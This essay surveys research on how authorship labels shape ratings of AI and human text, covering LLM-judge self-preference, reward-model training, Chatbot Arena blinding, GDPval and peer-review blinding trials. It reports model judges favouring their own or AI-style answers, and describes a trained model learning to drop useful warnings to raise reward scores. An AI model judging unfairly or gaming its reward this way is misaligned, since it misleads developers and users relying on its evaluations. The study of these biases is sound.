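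Some people are much better than others at recognizing AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read articles from American newspapers and magazines, mixed with AI articles written to the same titles. Four never used chatbots or used them only for tasks other than writing. They attributed 57% of GPT-4o's articles to AI, but also 52% of the human ones, and their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The other five often used chatbots for writing. Without any training or feedback, they correctly identified 93% of the AI articles and wrongly attributed about 3% of the human ones to AI.

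These five went on to read 300 articles in total, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or told the AI to make sound human. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. They looked for words that chatbots overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic conclusions. The less experienced readers suspected AI whenever they saw a fancy word or a neutral tone. They also wrongly expected people to write more grammatically than AI, as the profile readers had.

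After one expert did very well, Russell and colleagues recruited the other four because they had similar backgrounds. The study therefore shows that accurate detection is possible, but not how common it is. The skill may also fail on a new model. One expert identified at least 26 of 30 AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 5 of 30 by OpenAI's later model o1-pro, and none when o1-pro was told to sound human.

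The effect of accurate guessing on ratings depends on how raters use their guesses. Suppose they take 0.3 points off any text they believe AI wrote. If they guess as the inexperienced readers did, AI articles lose 0.17 points on average and human articles lose 0.16, so the comparison between them is almost unaffected. If they guess as the experts did, AI articles lose 0.28 and human articles lose 0.01, so removing the label would remove very little of the penalty. The guessing rates come from people who were asked to look for AI, though, and someone judging whether an answer is helpful may not think about its origin at all.

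### Separating the style from the supposed author

If unlabelled AI text gets low ratings, raters may dislike the style or the author they have in mind. Researchers can separate the two by showing the same content in two styles, each with a human label, an AI label and no label. As long as readers believe the labels, two texts with the same label have the same supposed author, so any difference in their ratings comes from the style. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

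| | Human label | AI label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Typical chatbot style | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The chatbot style lowers a text's rating by 0.3 points under either label and by 0.6 points without one, so the other 0.3 comes from readers' guesses about the author. If readers suspect AI in 20% of the plain texts and 70% of the chatbot-style ones, and the AI label lowers ratings by 0.6 points, we would expect the guesses to lower the rating of the chatbot style by (0.7 − 0.2) × 0.6 = 0.3 points. This assumes that suspecting AI lowers a rating as much as seeing the AI label does.

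Guesses are hard to measure without affecting the ratings. Asking people to guess before they rate, as Zhu and colleagues did, makes everyone think about authorship, while asking afterwards lets their opinion of the text influence their guess. A separate group of readers could do the guessing instead.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) had readers rate paragraphs on 29 questions about the text and its writer, such as how confident the writer seemed, without telling them who wrote the paragraphs or that AI might be involved. This avoided raising suspicion and is a good way to measure how people react to AI-assisted writing in ordinary reading. But it doesn't separate the effect of the style from the effect of the supposed author, since readers who guessed from the style that AI was involved could still rate the writer lower for that reason.

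Readers guess how much effort an author put into a story, as well as whether the author is an AI. In *Know Your Author*, people who thought a story had taken more effort enjoyed it more, even when they knew that AI had written it. Apparent effort may make a story more enjoyable, or people may assume that a story they enjoyed took effort.

### Whether models recognise their own writing

Text from a chatbot usually contains enough information to identify the model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish texts by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new texts, compared with 20% for random guessing. The models differed mainly in word choice, and the differences persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the texts.

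That classifier had learned from many examples with known authors. A model judge has no such training, but it might still recognise its own style. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others, and *self-recognition* is its ability to tell which output is its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposed that self-recognition causes self-preference.

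In one study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then saw one of its own summaries next to one by a person or another model. In separate prompts, it had to choose the better summary and identify its own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person.

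The researchers then used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and accuracy rose above 90%. The trained versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more, and the relationship was roughly linear. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove causation. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, fell on the same line, which the researchers took as evidence that the training itself had not created the pattern. But the same pattern would appear if the recognition and preference questions both measured a model's general tendency to pick its own text.

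Newer models did badly on a harder test. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, one text at a time and asked which of the ten had written it. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. They may have done worse than the models in the earlier test partly because they had nothing to compare each text with. GPT-4 and the others in that test were also worse at recognising their own summaries when shown them one at a time.

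The models' written reasoning often associated GPT and Claude with high-quality text. This suggests that a judge may guess the author from the text's quality, whereas the self-recognition account assumes that the judge recognizes the author first. But Bai and colleagues tested only whether models can name an author, and a judge could respond to its own style without being able to identify it.

### A preference for predictable text

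A rival explanation for self-preference does not involve recognition. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, called a token. It can also assign probabilities to the tokens of a text that someone else wrote. *Perplexity* measures how much the text surprises the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. The perplexity is 4 if every token has a probability of 1/4, and 20 if every token has a probability of 1/20. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, so a judge that rates predictable text higher will tend to rate its own text higher.

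Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured self-preference in eight models and found the most in GPT-4. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's. Some of this gap may not be favouritism. People had preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of these pairs, and a model that usually wins may lose mostly by small margins, which are harder to judge.

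Wataoka and colleagues could also calculate perplexity for six open models. Most of the six gave higher ratings to predictable answers, and four did so more strongly than people did. When answers were similarly predictable, four of the six were also about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own. This supports the idea that the ratings depend on predictability rather than authorship. But the researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because they could not calculate its perplexity.

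Later evidence suggests that predictability is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour their own work. Among the outputs most predictable to the judge, the ratio was still 1.48 for programming tasks, though only 1.03 for health questions. Judges also favoured their own work more when they had identified it as theirs. That fits the self-recognition account, but it would also happen if judges identified answers as their own because they rated them highly.

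Style seems to account for much of the effect. Self-preference disappeared, and if anything reversed slightly, when Chae and colleagues showed unlabeled story-ingredient selections, which have no writing style. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reports that *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reduced self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in the same style.

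### Whether the judge's own answers are better

A strong model may choose its own answers simply because they are right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on maths, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. In maths comparisons where only one answer was right and the open model Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest judges, picked its own, it was correct 97% of the time.

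When Qwen's answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen still picked its own 86% of the time. Such cases were rare because Qwen made few mistakes, so a judge's high overall accuracy can hide a strong bias on the questions it gets wrong.

Even this may not be favouritism, because a model that makes a mistake when solving a problem may repeat it when checking a solution. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answers with another model's wrong answers to the same questions. If the judge still chose the wrong answer, self-preference could not be the reason.

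In their version of the maths test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54% chance of being better than the right ones. That was 20 points higher than it gave other models' wrong answers, which suggests some real self-preference, though the comparison used only 20 questions. Across all 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. On the summarisation tasks from the 2024 research, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less support than they gave other models' weaker summaries. That result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were weaker.

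Judges also differ in whether they favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored almost equally. More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more biased. By Żatuchin's count, eight of the 20 favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

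Reasoning before the verdict does not reliably reduce the bias. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced the preference for wrong answers, but when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the results were inconsistent and Qwen models sometimes became more biased.

If judges like the way AI models write in general, they will also like the wrong answers that the researchers swapped in as a control. The comparison would then show little self-preference, even if the judges treated human writing unfairly.

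### A shared preference for model-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested for this broader preference. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, each wrote their own versions. The same models then saw a human and an AI description without labels, in both orders, and recommended one product, paper or film. The researchers compared their choices with those of people who saw the same kinds of pairs:

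| Text | Written by | AI text chosen by models | AI text chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Product descriptions | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The models chose the AI text more often than people did in every case but the last. Laurito and colleagues treat the human choices as a rough measure of quality, and the difference as bias. The measure is very rough because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of text. A few people with unusual tastes could account for the 12-point gap on GPT-4's film summaries, though probably not for the 53-point gap on products. Some of the research assistants may also have recognised the AI text and disliked it for that reason, which would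 widen the gap without any bias in the models.

Another reason the product results are the most convincing is that the models wrote the descriptions from a list of details taken from the original, so both versions covered much the same facts. For films, the models had only the title and year, so the summaries could differ in content as well as style.

Żatuchin reanalysed these data to test whether each model favoured its own writing or AI writing in general. The analysis separated the appeal of each model's text to all the judges, each judge's preference for AI text, and any extra preference a judge had for its own text. This extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may be zero. By contrast, each of the five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands,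 and discloses that the question bears on its business, but the data are public, so others can check the calculation.

Judges may also favour models closely related to themselves. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Żatuchin reports that judges that never scored their own output still favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The effect is modest compared with the gap on product descriptions, but it could change the ranking of two similar models.

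### Favouring AI text but not the AI label

Model judges often choose AI text when they see no labels, yet many of the same kinds of judge favour whichever text has a human label. These findings are compatible because the style and the label are different pieces of information, and each can affect the choice. The second study in *The human-authorship halo* found both effects, since its 14 models slightly preferred the AI retellings to Queneau's when they saw no labels:

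| Labels | AI text chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 54.5% |
| True | 39.9% |
| Swapped | 65.7% |

In the formula that reward models use, the AI text leads by 0.18 in *r* when no labels are shown. With true labels it trails by 0.41, and with swapped labels it leads by 0.65. True labels therefore moved the difference by about 0.6 against the AI text, and swapped labels moved it by about 0.5 in its favour. Each shift is roughly three times the judges' slight preference for the AI text without labels.

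The same pattern is clearer in single styles. In the first study, the models chose GPT-4's science-fiction version 79% of the time without labels, 46% with true labels and 85% with swapped labels. Popov also found that all three judges marked down texts with AI file names, yet under a neutral file name they generally scored texts by their own model family higher than expected, with Claude Sonnet as the exception.

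Unlabelled AI text often gets good ratings. It should get bad ones if judges inferred from the style that AI wrote it and treated that inference like an AI label, so they either do not make the inference or give it much less weight than an explicit label. They can probably make it when asked, since GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones, but they do not seem to consider who wrote a text when they are only asked to rate it.

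A judge that penalises a true AI label can still choose the AI text most of the time if its preference for the text is stronger than the penalty. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, which is log-odds of 2.1. If true labels reduced this by 0.59, as they did for the literary texts, the models would still choose the AI descriptions about 82% of the time. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the real figure could be quite different.

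## Blinded and unblinded collection of preferences

Anyone who collects preferences has to decide what to tell raters about each answer's origin. That decision can change which answer wins, and a small extension of the formula that reward models use shows when it will.

### A model of labelled choices

Suppose that a rater compares answers A and B, and that the chance of choosing A is

P(A chosen) = σ(qA − qB + bA − bB)

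Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An answer's quality, *q*, is its appeal to raters who see no label, and *b* is the source effect of its label. Both are measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning.

Suppose an AI answer wins 60% of blinded comparisons with a human one. Without labels, both source effects are zero, so the AI answer's lead in quality is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. If raters instead see true labels, and the AI label lowers an answer's score by 0.5 while the human label has no effect, the AI answer's lead in score becomes 0.405 − 0.5 = −0.095. Its win rate falls to σ(−0.095) = 0.476, or about 48%, so a developer would draw the opposite conclusion about which author writes better.

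If both answers carry the AI label and the label lowers each score by 0.5, the effects cancel and the 60% does not change. Raters who dislike AI writing can therefore still compare two AI models fairly.

The effects of a label don't cancel out when raters score one answer at a time. If the AI label lowers scores by half a point on a 7-point scale, an answer that would have scored 5.2 gets 4.7, and a developer who keeps only answers that score at least 5 will discard it. The effects also don't cancel out when the label lowers some answers' ratings more than others. Imagine two equally good replies to a bereaved person, one offering practical help and one saying "I know how you feel". If the AI label lowers the practical reply's rating by 0.2 and the sympathetic one's by 0.8, raters might prefer the sympathetic reply only 35% of the time, although both replies carry the same label. These numbers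 are invented, but in the studies of emotional support, the AI label lowered ratings of caring more than ratings of understanding.

Choices made under true labels reveal only the sum of quality and source effect. Swapping the labels separates them, because the label's effect then has the opposite sign, and averaging the log-odds from the two conditions leaves the difference in quality. The experiments with human raters by Zhu and colleagues and in *The human-authorship halo* allow a check on this, since they also had an unlabelled condition:

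| Task | Human text chosen, no labels | Prediction from true and swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased paragraph | 48.8% | 48.0% |
| News summary | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Persuasive text | 48.9% | 47.4% |
| Passage in a set style | 44.7% | 45.3% |

Three of the four predictions are within two points. The larger error on news summaries could be chance, or the labels may have affected human and AI summaries differently, which the simple version of the model doesn't allow for.

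### How a label reaches the reward model

When raters see authorship labels, the input to the reward model trained on their choices usually omits them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects the feedback but is missing from the training data. The choices still reflect the label's effect, so the reward model will learn it as an effect of whatever text features tend to accompany the label.

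Suppose that 90% of AI answers and 20% of human answers open by complimenting the question. Raters don't mind the compliment, and the answers are equally good, but the AI label lowers an answer's score by 0.5. In 100 pairs of one AI and one human answer, we would expect only the AI answer to have the compliment in 72 pairs and only the human answer to have it in 2. The reward model learns nothing about compliments from the other 26 pairs, where both answers have one or neither does. An answer with the AI label wins 38% of the time, so answers with the compliment win about 28 of the 74 pairs where only one answer has it. The reward model can fit this by subtracting 0.47 from the score of any answer that opens with a compliment, which is nearly the label's full effect.

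A developer who trains a language model against this reward model will teach it to drop the compliment, which few users would miss. But the model would also learn to drop a useful feature, such as a warning about side effects, if AI answers included it more often than human ones. Dropping the warning would raise the model's scores while making its answers worse. The reward model would also give lower scores to people whose writing has these features.

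None of this happens if both answers in every pair carry the same label and the label lowers their ratings equally. If it lowers one rating more than the other, as with the two replies to the bereaved person, the reward model learns to give "I know how you feel" a lower score. That may be the right result for a chatbot whose users know it is an AI.

Mixing labelling conditions in one dataset also leads the reward model to average across them. If a comforting reply wins 80% of comparisons under a human label and 40% under an AI label, and half the raters see each label, the model will predict about 60%, which is wrong for both groups. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that standard training combines preferences across hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they would beat the alternatives. It proposes estimating a range of possible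 scores for each answer instead of one. From a wide range, the developer could tell that something outside the text is influencing raters, but not that it is the label.

Recording the label is more direct. The developer can give it to the reward model as an extra input during training, then supply the same label for every answer when using the model. This works best if some texts appeared under more than one label. Otherwise the reward model may still fail to separate the label's effect on ratings from the effect of style.

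### What raters are told now

Published instructions suggest that raters of AI answers often know that AI wrote all the answers, but not which model wrote each one. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, tell raters that they will see "two responses from different AI models" and call these only Response 1 and Response 2. Raters score each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and other qualities, then say which is better and by how much. By the reasoning above, a dislike of AI would largely cancel out in the comparison but would still affect the separate scores, so comparing those scores with ratings of human answers collected elsewhere would be a mistake.

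Under the guidelines, raters must also skip any task about the assistant's identity, licence or characteristics, including a request for words that rhyme with its name. This protects the blinding, because an honest answer could reveal the model. A model trained on the dataset would therefore learn little about how to describe itself.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 people in five countries ranked answers by their own preferences. They were instructed to talk to "the model" about something important to them and told that their input would help shape AI-generated content, so they had little reason to think that people wrote the answers. Llama 3.3 70B generated all the candidates, so there were no competing models' reputations to hide, and the AI label was the same for every answer.

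Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public site that hides models' names until visitors have voted. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any question, receives answers from two models, and votes for one or says that they tie or are both bad. The site ranks the models with the logistic formula above, without the source effects. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

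According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena votes, this procedure prevents people from judging a model by its reputation. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* confirms that the site was still using it in November 2026. Developers can also test unreleased models there under anonymous labels.

A model in a blinded comparison can still reveal its identity by naming itself or its maker. Chiang and colleagues filter out conversations that contain names such as "GPT", "Claude" or "OpenAI". If the filter only matches names, it also discards unrelated conversations, such as questions about Claude Monet.

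Arena has a second mode, Side by Side, in which users pick two named models and compare their answers. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site collects these votes for research but doesn't count them in its rankings. Comparing them with the anonymous votes doesn't isolate the effect of a model's name, because users choose the models in Side by Side. Someone who picks a favourite to test against a rival may ask different questions from someone who gets two models at random. Arena would have to show names to a random share of its ordinary voters to get a clean estimate.

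Also hiding whether work came from an AI matters most when people compare human and AI work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's models and their rivals on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the relevant occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by professionals and some by models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

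The researchers removed model names from the file names but left style and content alone, and they acknowledge that experts may have recognised some of the work. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Under the choice model, the properly blinded figure would have been about 60% if every expert had recognised Claude's work and marked it down by 0.5, and about 50% if one in five had. These estimates are rough because the figure counts ties as successes, and nobody has shown that the experts recognised Claude's work or marked it down.

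### Evidence from peer review

Academic journals and conferences have argued about blinding for decades, and some have tested it. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote a paper but authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into a group that saw authors' names and affiliations and a group that didn't, and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. They then estimated how much a paper's authorship changed the odds of a positive score from a reviewer who could see it, holding constant the quality score from the blinded reviewers. The last column applies their estimates to a paper that would otherwise have a 40% chance:

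| Paper has an author who is | Odds multiplied by | In log-odds | 40% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous in the field | 1.63 | 0.49 | 52% |
| At a top university | 1.58 | 0.46 | 51% |
| At a top company | 2.10 | 0.74 | 58% |
| A woman | 0.78 (not significant) | −0.25 | 34% |

The effect of a famous author is almost exactly the same size as the 0.5 in the worked case, but in the opposite direction. Yet the average scores of the two groups of reviewers did not differ significantly. Names changed which papers did well more than they changed the overall level of scores, so organizers who looked only at the averages would have concluded that blinding made no difference.

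These estimates may be somewhat too high. Two blinded reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so their average is a noisy measure of quality. If papers from top companies really are better in ways that the blinded scores missed, the estimated effect of the name includes some of that difference in quality. The reviewers had also chosen which papers they wanted to review. Those who saw names asked for 22% fewer papers and favoured papers from top universities and companies, so the two groups may have differed in their interest in the papers they received.

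Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided the problem of measuring quality by sending every reviewer the same manuscript. Its authors were Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 people to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither:

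| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision | Log-odds of avoiding rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% | 1.23 |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% | 0.07 |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% | −0.64 |

Compared with no name, Smith's name helped by 1.16 and Inoua's hurt by 0.71. Smith's name even raised ratings of how appropriate the figures and tables were. The gap between the two names is 1.87, more than twice the gap of about 0.7 that the choice model gives between human and AI labels on the rephrased paragraphs. However, recommending rejection and choosing a paragraph are very different decisions.

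The experiment used one manuscript and an exceptionally famous author, so a typical author's name should have a smaller effect. A name can also suggest nationality or ethnicity, so fame may not explain the whole gap.

Huber and colleagues also tested invitations that named an author. People who knew Inoua had written the paper when they agreed to review it were less harsh than those who learned his name later, and their recommendations did not differ significantly from those for the anonymous version. Similarly, if a developer advertises a job as rating AI answers, people who dislike AI may not apply, and the measured penalty for AI labels would then be smaller than among the public.

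Other research finds smaller effects. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts with different countries and universities attached. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings, though a university is a vaguer signal than a Nobel laureate's name. But a three-year randomised trial by the British Ecological Society, reported in *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial*, found less bias when reviewers couldn't see who the authors were.

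Voluntary blinding works less well because the authors who benefit most from their names are the least likely to hide them. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher encouraged authors to anonymise their papers, and found that more prestigious first authors were less likely to do so. A missing name then becomes a hint that the author is unknown. If a platform let contributors decide whether to disclose that they had used AI, raters could likewise learn to draw conclusions from a missing disclosure.

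In peer review, experts who spend hours on a text still respond to the name on it, so hiring better raters may not remove the need to blind them. Peer review doesn't show how large the AI penalty is, though, because fame is a different kind of label.

### Choosing by purpose

Blinding is the better choice for measuring the text, and disclosure for predicting how people who know the source will respond. Some practical questions need a mixture:

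| Question | What to tell raters |
|---|---|
| Is the model's report as good as a professional's? | Nothing about either author |
| Which of two models writes better answers? | That AI wrote both, but not which model |
| Which reply should a chatbot give a grieving user? | That AI wrote both |
| Will customers accept letters that carry an AI notice? | The notice, in the wording that customers will see |

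More blinding isn't always better. When a user is grieving, for example, raters who think a person wrote the reply might strongly prefer one that claims to share the loss, but the same reply might offend users who know they are talking to a chatbot. Ratings that leave out the label's effect in this case would lead the developer to train the wrong behaviour.

For the letters, the company needs ratings from people who have seen the label, because good prose won't help if customers stop reading at the words "written by AI". But these ratings go out of date sooner than blinded ones, because they also reflect the current reputation of AI or of a particular model. If that reputation changes, the developer has to collect them again, whereas blinded ratings of the same text should change only as tastes do.

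Telling raters that AI wrote both answers while hiding the models' names is a sensible default for training a chatbot. It matches what users generally know about the author, and it keeps raters from favoring a famous model because of its name. A developer who adds human-written answers to the dataset has to choose a different labeling policy, because telling raters that AI wrote everything would be false and accurate labels would differ within a pair.

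### Designs that keep both kinds of rating

A developer may want to know both how good the text is and how much the label changes its reception. Several designs provide this information or protect the blinded part of it:

| Design | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rate blind, then reveal | A blinded rating and a disclosed one from the same person | The earlier rating influences the later one |
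| Randomise labels | An estimate of the source effect | Some raters receive false information |
| Remove self-identification | Better blinding | Lost context, or altered answers |
| Record guesses | A check on whether blinding worked | Raters start thinking about authorship |
| Swap labels for model judges | The judge's source effect | More runs for every comparison |

A study can collect ratings blind, then reveal who wrote each answer and let raters revise their ratings. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on how AI assistants handle private information, uses a similar sequence for a different purpose. Raters compared two responses, recorded a preference and explained it. The website then showed them an AI-generated comparison of the responses and let them edit their judgements. The designers hid the comparison at first so that it wouldn't influence the initial judgement. The same interface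 could reveal the author instead, provided that it saved the ratings from before and after the reveal.

The second rating probably understates the effect of disclosure. After reviews were submitted at the 2017 conference, all reviewers could see the authors' names and change their scores during discussion. Blinded reviewers made 41 changes, compared with 32 by reviewers who had known the names all along, a difference that could be chance. Names influenced reviewers who saw them from the start, but there was no sign that they had much influence on those who had already scored the papers. This is only suggestive, because Tomkins and colleagues did not specifically test whether scores for famous authors rose. The design gives a trustworthy blinded rating, but a separate group that sees the label from the start would give a better estimate of the response to disclosure.

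Revealing the author after every item also teaches raters what each author's writing looks like. An Arena user who has seen the models' names after each of a hundred votes may recognise some models in the next vote. Waiting until the end of a session to reveal authors would prevent this within the session, but it would mean asking raters to reconsider answers they have half forgotten.

Fully randomising the labels gives a crossed design, in which some labels are false. Tomkins and colleagues ruled out lying to any participant. They even decided against omitting the experiment from their call for papers, because they felt this would amount to a lie.

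Deception is also a practical problem with professional raters, who do the same job repeatedly. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. Someone who catches one false label, perhaps on a text labelled as human whose writer mentions being an AI, may ignore every label after that. Warning raters that some labels are false is more honest but has much the same effect.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by randomising whether raters see a true label or none, as Böhm and colleagues did, though this gives a less complete estimate. Huber and colleagues used a paper that Smith and Inoua had written together, so naming either one alone was truthful, although incomplete. Researchers could similarly use a text written jointly by a person and a model, telling one group that a person had worked on it and another that AI had. This would still mislead by omission, and it would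 measure reactions to joint work, not to text by AI alone.

Huber and colleagues told reviewers that their reports would be part of a scientific study but did not say what it was testing. About 81% of those who had accepted the invitation agreed to continue. Asking for consent this way reduces the number of participants. Researchers should also tell raters afterwards about any false labels.

A developer comparing two labelling conditions needs about 250 independent choices in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the preference rate from 60% to 48% at the usual 5% significance level. That fall is a drop of about 0.5 in log-odds. Detecting a drop of 0.1, from 60% to about 57.6%, takes about 6,500 choices in each condition. Collecting that many is feasible with short answers and online raters. But if each comparison takes over an hour, as in GDPval, even 250 choices in each condition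 would take more than 500 hours of experts' time.

Deleting a model's name from a file is easy and does little harm, but removing other clues to its identity changes what raters evaluate. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes stripping out model-specific formatting and some stylistic markers before model judges rank the answers. If a model's habit of using tables makes its answers clearer, this removes a real advantage. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues kept such features and accepted weaker blinding.

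*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) takes an intermediate approach in a later evaluation based on GDPval's tasks. The same software pipeline extracts the content of the AI's work and the expert's, along with images of how each looks, and passes these to a model judge with the identities masked. Using one pipeline for both avoids accidentally favoring either, but the judge could miss anything the pipeline fails to extract, such as a working formula in a spreadsheet.

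Some good answers identify their author as an AI. For example, "I'm an AI and can't examine you, so please see a doctor" is honest and useful, and deleting the first half would hide a difference that raters ought to reward. It is better to keep such sentences when all the answers come from AI, and to analyse pairs containing them separately when some answers come from people.

Raters can guess authorship from style, so a developer who relies on blinding should check how often they do. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 students compared an AI-written reply with a real one from a discussion platform. On the same page, they said which looked more like a real user's and which they would rather "like". Asking both questions together is efficient, but trying to spot the human reply may lead raters to prefer whichever one seems human. Having separate people make the guesses avoids this but costs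 more.

The guesses show whether the blinding worked, but they can't separate a penalty for the supposed author from a dislike of the style.

Swapping labels is worth doing when the judge is a model, because it deceives no person and takes only computing time. The time needed grows with the number of models. Saraf and colleagues needed four conditions for three models, and the same design would need nine for eight.

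Hiding names may do little to reduce bias in a judge that favours its own style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Without names, their average preference for their own answers was 1.240 on the study's scale. When the researchers named the model behind every answer, which they did for 200 questions, this preference fell by 0.094, or about 8%. *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite for GPT-4o, which showed little preference for its own answers until the answers were labelled. It then awarded itself more wins, an increase that the paper puts at 13 percentage points.

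A developer can't tell in advance which kind of judge it has. The swap test reveals a judge that responds to names, but a judge that favours its own style can pass it. To find that bias, the developer also has to compare the judge's blinded choices with people's choices or with known correct answers.
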